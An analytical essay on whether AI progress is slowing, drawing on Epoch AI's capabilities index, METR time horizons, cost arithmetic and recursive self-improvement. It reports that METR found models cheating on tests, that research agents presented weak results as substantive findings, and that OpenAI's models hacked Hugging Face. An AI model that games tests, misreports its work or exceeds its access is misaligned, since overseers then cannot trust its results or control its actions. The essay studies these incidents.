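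The table shows the best score over time. The figures up to Claude Fable 5 come from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026. The last figure is from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, where scores for the same model can differ by about a point.

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
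| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

Progress came closest to a plateau in the 13 months after GPT-4's release, when the best score rose by only 1.4 points, much less than the uncertainty in GPT-4's own score. For about a year, the 2023 essay on Peak LLM could have seemed right to its early readers. Then the best score rose 15 points in eight months. Ordinary models supplied only about 2.4 points of that gain, and the rest came from OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1, which write out working notes before they answer.

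There have been shorter pauses since. Between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and mid-November, when Newport and others were asking whether AI would get much better, the best score rose by 0.3 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then raised it by nearly three points in a day. After Claude Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, no model released by mid-August beat it, but in September GPT-6 Astra scored slightly above the long-run trend. New models arrive irregularly, so a flat quarter is weak evidence that progress has stopped.

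Epoch AI has estimated the rate of progress in two analyses. In the first, which goes back to December 2021, it found a rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, although the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. In the second, which starts with GPT-4 and separates models by type, it found that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning. The two analyses give different rates for the earlier, slower period but very similar recent rates. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the best score also rose at about 15 points a year.

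These figures rule out a plateau in measured ability up to September 2026. They also provide a way to test the claim that progress has peaked. If the trend continues, the best score will reach about 170 at the end of December 2026. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record-setting model at that date is roughly 166 to 176. If the best model released around then only matched GPT-6 Astra, its score would be at or just below the bottom of that range. One such result could be due to chance, but several in a row would be evidence of a slowdown.

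An average over many benchmarks can also hide a stall in one subject. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a version of the index that covers only mathematics. It scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

### METR's time horizon

An index score of 166 has no obvious meaning outside the index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wanted a measure in human terms, and introduced one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it as follows:

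1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of a few very slow people.)
2. An agent running on the model attempts each task several times, currently six.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

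The curve has the same shape as the one for benchmark scores, with the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. If t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, it can be written

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the same model about 4 hours at 80% success. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, those two figures make k equal to 1. The model would then have a 67% chance on an eight-hour task and a 33% chance on a 32-hour one. For a 99% chance, the task would have to be about ten minutes long.

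The last figure is only an extrapolation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the calculation shows why a 16-hour horizon doesn't justify handing over two days' work without checking it.

The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can run by itself, because agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. An agent doesn't always have an even chance of completing a task at the horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. As with attack success rates, the average combines easy and hard cases that look alike.

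In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's was about three and a half hours. METR later measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and then at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

METR's newest results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon grew elevenfold in the 13 months after GPT-5, a doubling time of a little over three and a half months. The tasks changed in between, so this is only a rough check.

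METR has published several estimates of how long the horizon takes to double. Even small differences between them imply quite different amounts of growth over a year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, all models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2025 paper, possible faster pace in 2024 | 4 months | 8-fold |
| January 2026 revision, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
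| November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The estimates cover different periods and tasks, and each depends on a modest number of leading models. The 89-day figure also predates METR's March 2026 correction of a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Epoch AI finds a smaller acceleration in METR's data (40%, in October 2024) than in its own index (90%, in April 2024). A 40% acceleration would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Even at the slowest of these rates, progress is far from a plateau.

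### How the scale changes the shape of the curve

People who look at the index see a straight line, while people who look at time horizons see exponential growth. Both charts can describe the same progress. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T months, after t months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/T).

If the doubling time T is four months, the horizon doubles three times a year, an eightfold increase. An index that rises 15 points a year then gains 5 points per doubling. Naam cites about the same figure as a rule of thumb for the models METR has tested. The table shows both measures for a hypothetical model.

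| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 150 | 165 | 180 |
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours |

The index gains 15 points each year, while the horizon gains seven hours in the first year and 56 in the second. On a chart with a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height, the horizon would also be a straight line. So both "exponential" and "linear" can be accurate descriptions of progress, and people who disagree about which is right may only be disagreeing about which axis to use.

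The scale matters just as much when judging a slowdown. If the index grew at a third of its recent rate, progress would appear to slow sharply on that scale, but by the same rule of thumb the horizon would still double every year.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that to tell whether progress is exponential or stalling, we need a scale whose units always represent the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. He thinks no such scale exists for AI ability. A small gain on a benchmark might reflect a large gain in what a model can do, or the reverse.

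This is a strong objection to precise claims about acceleration, because stretching one part of the scale can turn a steady rate into a rising one. It is a weaker objection to the finding that models are still improving, because stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the models on it. GPT-6 Astra stays above GPT-5, and GPT-5 above GPT-4. Someone could choose a scale on which the latest gains look tiny, but they would need a reason for choosing it. Hours of human work at least have a meaning that doesn't depend on the index.

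### Whether progress is still speeding up

High scores, steady progress and accelerating progress are different things, but people often offer evidence of one as evidence of another. GPT-6 Astra's record score is evidence of a high level, but it would have been a record even if progress had slowed greatly. The index is evidence of a steady rate, because it has stayed close to a straight line for two years. Progress sped up in 2024, but Epoch AI's public data since then doesn't clearly show a second increase in pace.

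The evidence for a second increase comes mostly from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly Anthropic's models had been improving. Zvi, a blogger who finds the report alarming, summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change. The acceleration is clearer when unreleased models are included.

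Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also notes that the finding concerns scores on well-specified tests.

A company's progress can also speed up because it is catching up with the leader. In August 2025 Anthropic's best public model was 5.6 points behind GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, and by June 2026 Anthropic had the leading model. Over that period its best score rose at about 21 points a year, while the best score from any company rose at about 15. Naam makes the same point about Anthropic's public record. This doesn't explain away METR's finding, which includes models that the public hasn't seen, but one company's acceleration doesn't by itself show that the whole field is speeding up.

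### Where the measurements become unreliable

As models improve, they reach the top of every scale used to measure them. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026. It had few tasks that long, so the upper end of the curve depended on a handful of results and on the curve's assumed shape. The November update added tasks that take people far longer, but long tasks are expensive to build and time because someone has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

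METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. A model cheats when it exploits a flaw in the test to pass without doing the task. METR uses LLMs and keyword searches to find such runs, and people then review them and can change the score. Counting a cheated run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to do the task without cheating.

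The higher figure is about 25 times the lower one. That is four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. How cheating is scored can therefore change the result more than a new generation of models does.

Epoch AI's index has a similar weakness at the top. The curve behind it approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability and has to be replaced with a slightly lower one. With α at 1, a replacement score of 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the index with better-founded estimates of uncertainty. Soon afterwards, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raised this problem with the new version. The choice of replacement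 score affects the leading models' index scores more as those models saturate more tests.

These faults cast doubt on estimates of how fast the best models are improving, but much less doubt on whether they have improved. Even at 11 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is about three times GPT-5's. If progress had stopped, both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons would have to overstate each new generation by more than the last. That isn't impossible, since suppliers can train models for the kinds of task that both measures contain. The best protection against this is to test models on other kinds of work.

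### Work that a program cannot mark

METR's original tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check, so it is also the kind of task at which reinforcement learning improves models most. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that such tasks are unrealistic. METR largely agrees, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran a test.

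Progress extends beyond programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, though often with poorer data. METR found similar exponential trends, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a week-long horizon in programming could have a horizon of minutes in another field.

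In its November update, METR also tested models' judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that judgement lags behind programming, but not whether it has stopped improving. To measure that, METR would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models.

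Naam compares the benchmarks with work inside AI companies. From the companies' own data, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons predicted from the index would be 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth as long. Adjusting for this would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, which messy instructions and faulty tools may explain.

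Performance can be low and still improve quickly. Naam argues that real-world horizons are also growing much more slowly than the benchmarks predict. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, from 23% to 46%.

Users may not welcome a more capable model either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger Zvi, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and reports that most of the feedback was negative. The post collected reactions and was not a survey, but people who find a new model worse to work with may be right that it is worse for their own work.

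### Output and cost

Measures of finished work can rise much less than measures of ability, even if AI performs as well at work as it does on benchmarks. Suppose a new release of a program takes a team 100 hours, 40 of them spent writing code and the rest on deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes writing the code three times as fast, those 40 hours shrink to about 13 and the release takes about 73, so the team can produce 36% more releases in the same time. Even if writing the code took no time, the gain would be only 67%. Two people could therefore disagree about whether AI had transformed the team's work, though both measured correctly, because one counted lines of code and the other counted releases.

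The cost of a completed task behaves in a similar way. Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the computing needed to train a model of a given ability about sixfold each year. But a business also has to pay for failed attempts and for somebody to check the results. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs r and it succeeds with probability p, each completed task costs on average

(a + r) / p,

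assuming that the checker catches every mistake and the model simply tries again.

Suppose an attempt costs $6, checking it takes half an hour of a person's time, which costs $30, and half the attempts succeed. A completed task then costs $72 on average. If the price of an attempt falls to $1, the average falls only to $62. If the success rate also rises to 80%, it falls to about $39. The cheaper computing saves $10 and the greater reliability saves another $23, so a model that is cheaper but no more reliable saves little on work that people must check. The largest remaining cost is the half hour spent checking each attempt, which falls only when results become quicker to check or reliable enough that people can check only some of them.

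## Whether AI will speed up its own development

The best models' index scores have risen at a steady rate for two years, while companies have added more researchers, chips and money every year. For progress to accelerate, those inputs would have to grow even faster, or something new would have to add to them. The usual candidate is AI itself: better models would do more of the AI research, which would produce models that could do still more of it.

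People call AI speeding up its own development recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by the term. Two researchers point out in a July note published by METR (2026) that some people use it for any feedback at all, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves without human help. A post on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), summarises a September essay in which Dario Amodei argued that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry. He is clearly right in the weakest sense of the term, but the claim needs more evidence in the stronger senses.

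### The growth equation

A simple equation describes the feedback:

dA/dt = c·A^k.

A is the quality of AI, often measured as efficiency, meaning how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. The left side is the rate at which A improves, c is a constant, and k sets how strongly today's AI contributes to further improvement. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

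| k | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Growth is slower than exponential if k is between 0 and 1, exponential if k = 1, and faster than exponential if k is above 1. In the last row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months, making A infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats such a result as a sign that the equation must stop applying before then.

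The value of k depends on who does the research. A standard model in economics, from 1995, is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β),

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. λ is at most 1, because twice as many researchers duplicate some of each other's work. β is above 0, because later ideas are harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, k is 1 − β, which is less than 1. That fits the history of industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady growth has needed an ever-larger research effort.

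Now suppose AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A, and k becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is then faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems.

### Experiments, chips and human review

Research also needs things that AI labour can't replace. Suppose AI labour accounts for a share s of the research effort, and the rest is a fixed supply of experiments, chips and human review. Then k falls to 1 + sλ − β. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, k is 1.25 if AI supplies all of the effort, but 0.875 if equally capable AI supplies half.

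Experiments are probably the largest of these other inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. (Tom Cunningham is an economist, not the Cunningham who worked on Anthropic's classifiers.) A thousand AI researchers with brilliant ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them. Human review can also become a bottleneck. Claude now produces code faster than Anthropic's staff can check it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

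Progress can also stall because AI improves only part of the process. If training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing, and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven improvement to produce "growth spurts" that end when the step AI hasn't improved accounts for most of the computing.

The equation also assumes that every improvement feeds back at once, but a developer has to train and test a new model before it can help with the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that if each round takes at least some minimum time, A can't become infinite by any finite date, however much each round adds. If the first doubling took two years and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if no round could take less than three months,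 A would end up doubling every three months. That would still be extraordinarily fast growth, so the proof rules out only the most extreme scenario.

### What the companies report

Most of the evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from the companies doing it. The Next Web's 80% figure for Claude's share of Anthropic's code comes from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a model can write a lot of code for an experiment that wasn't worth running.

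Staff surveys come closer to measuring research, but they depend on people's impressions. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. A controlled study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI made them less productive, but the tools have improved greatly since.

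Anthropic introduced a more systematic measure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates each kind of research task on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that over 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, though none had reached AL5.

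IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at the figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages from July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries a risk.

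Even if every rating is correct, the index measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. If the 26% is a share of staff time, and having Claude lead those tasks cuts the human time on them to zero, the remaining 74% would still need people. The same staff could then do at most 35% more work, not counting any help they get on the other tasks. The rise from under 1% may also exaggerate the change, because many tasks could have been just below AL4 in February and needed only a small improvement to reach it.

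In September, OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Willison reproduces a chart from OpenAI's report showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The spending is good evidence that researchers find agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much more they discover by using them.

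### Agents given a real research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do a whole research project. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for use of the model and a further budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

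The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, much like those of the human researchers, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantive findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. As instructed, they got criticism from AI reviewers. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

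Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the original software caused them. The test is limited because it covers only two questions, and the graders, who knew that an AI had written the papers, might have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have appeared since. Still, the agents failed at deciding what was worth doing and when to start again, which an index of completed tasks can easily miss.

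The Decoder reports a similar result from a narrower test, in which METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a highly optimised version from March 2026. Each model could spend up to $10,000. METR estimated that human contributors needed about $2,500 of work for each further 1% of speed, and the models made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks only the apples it can reach. The robot may clear the lower branches very quickly, but progress then depends on people again until someone builds a taller robot.

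### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. Their estimate has three steps:

1. The efficiency of AI methods has roughly tripled each year, and so has the research effort. They infer that 1% more effort eventually brings about 1% more efficiency.
2. In Epoch AI's data, one more point on the Capabilities Index takes about 15% more efficiency.
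3. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%, or the next point will take longer than the last.

They then compared this threshold with what AI seems to contribute. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If researchers are now four times as productive, each point added about 9% to their productivity, three-fifths of the threshold.

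The true figure could be much lower, because the fourfold gain applies to people's work, which is only one part of the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. At that share, a fourfold gain for staff raises the total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point, and the loop would have to be five times stronger.

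In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) thinks the feedback loop of AI speeding up its own development would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He still expects very rapid progress, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

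Both calculations average over a period in which AI's contribution was growing. If researchers' productivity had doubled over just the last four index points, the gain would be above the threshold, at about 19% per point before allowing for the cost of chips. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the loop is probably getting stronger and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. In METR's July note, two of them add that none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming.

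A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. Suppose each 1% of growth from outside inputs leads AI to add a further g%, which leads to g times that amount again, and so on. The total is 1 + g + g² + …, or 1/(1 − g). At three-fifths of the threshold, g is 0.6 and long-run growth is 2.5 times what outside inputs would produce alone. At one-fifth, growth is 1.25 times that baseline. In both cases AI only multiplies the growth from outside inputs, so if staff and computing stop growing, progress gradually slows.

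METR's November assessment of Anthropic found roughly double the earlier pace, which is consistent with a stronger loop. METR cautions that much of the confidential evidence behind the assessment can plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic was also acquiring chips unusually fast, so AI's help is not the only possible cause. On the same day as the assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

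Faster AI research might also do little for other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that make AI more efficient, such as optimising code, from the broad skills that most of the economy needs. The loop requires only the narrow skills, so models could improve quickly at programming and mathematics while their judgement improves slowly. However, a narrow system might discover a better way of learning that improves the broad skills too.

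### Forecasts and what they forecast

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that "could autonomously build its own successor". In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of prediction, gave an 8% chance. Cunningham and colleagues quote both forecasts as evidence that acceleration is plausible.

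Clark and the METR panel were answering different questions, so the large gap between their forecasts doesn't show that he is more optimistic about the technology. His forecast would come true if a system built its successor without help, even if it took as long as people do and progress didn't accelerate. Progress could also triple in speed with people still in charge of every project. Neither number deserves much weight by itself, because Clark's company has an interest in the outcome and the METR panel made its forecasts before most of the evidence from 2026 existed.

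It may be hard to tell who is right until late. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people may be unable either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. It describes the public evidence as patchy and almost entirely dependent on what companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would help most, including how much companies spend on running AI researchers, for which they found no public data.

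### Chips, power and deliberate pauses

Progress could also slow because developers can't get enough chips or electricity, or because they choose to stop. None of these would mean that LLMs had reached a technical ceiling.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Their computing has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it, which can't continue indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply grows about 3.3-fold a year. If one company's computing grew fivefold a year, its share would rise from 12.5% to 50% in a little over three years, after which it could grow barely faster than the total supply.

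Better algorithms might not make up for a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that most algorithmic progress so far has mainly helped very large training runs. In the extreme case they consider, new algorithms add nothing once they outpace the available computing power, and models stop improving until more chips arrive. Revenue from existing models partly funds those chips, so even a modest delay in selling one model can slow development of the next.

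Data centres also need sites and electricity. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks shortages of energy or chips are unlikely to stall progress, because it sees no sign yet of progress flattening. But a shortage could arrive suddenly, so steady progress so far is weak evidence against one.

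The pauses of 2026 came from concern about safety. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei called for a broader slowdown backed by regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also urged a slower pace but thought companies could manage it themselves. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax". OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September and another version in November. Record scores usually arrive months apart, so a pause of a few weeks may not be visible on a chart.

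A long pause by every leading company would look just like a plateau on the same chart. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies warned in a signed statement, reproduced by Clark, that the world lacks the technical and political tools to arrange such a pause. If only one company stops, the others can overtake it, and the most capable models keep improving almost as fast as before.
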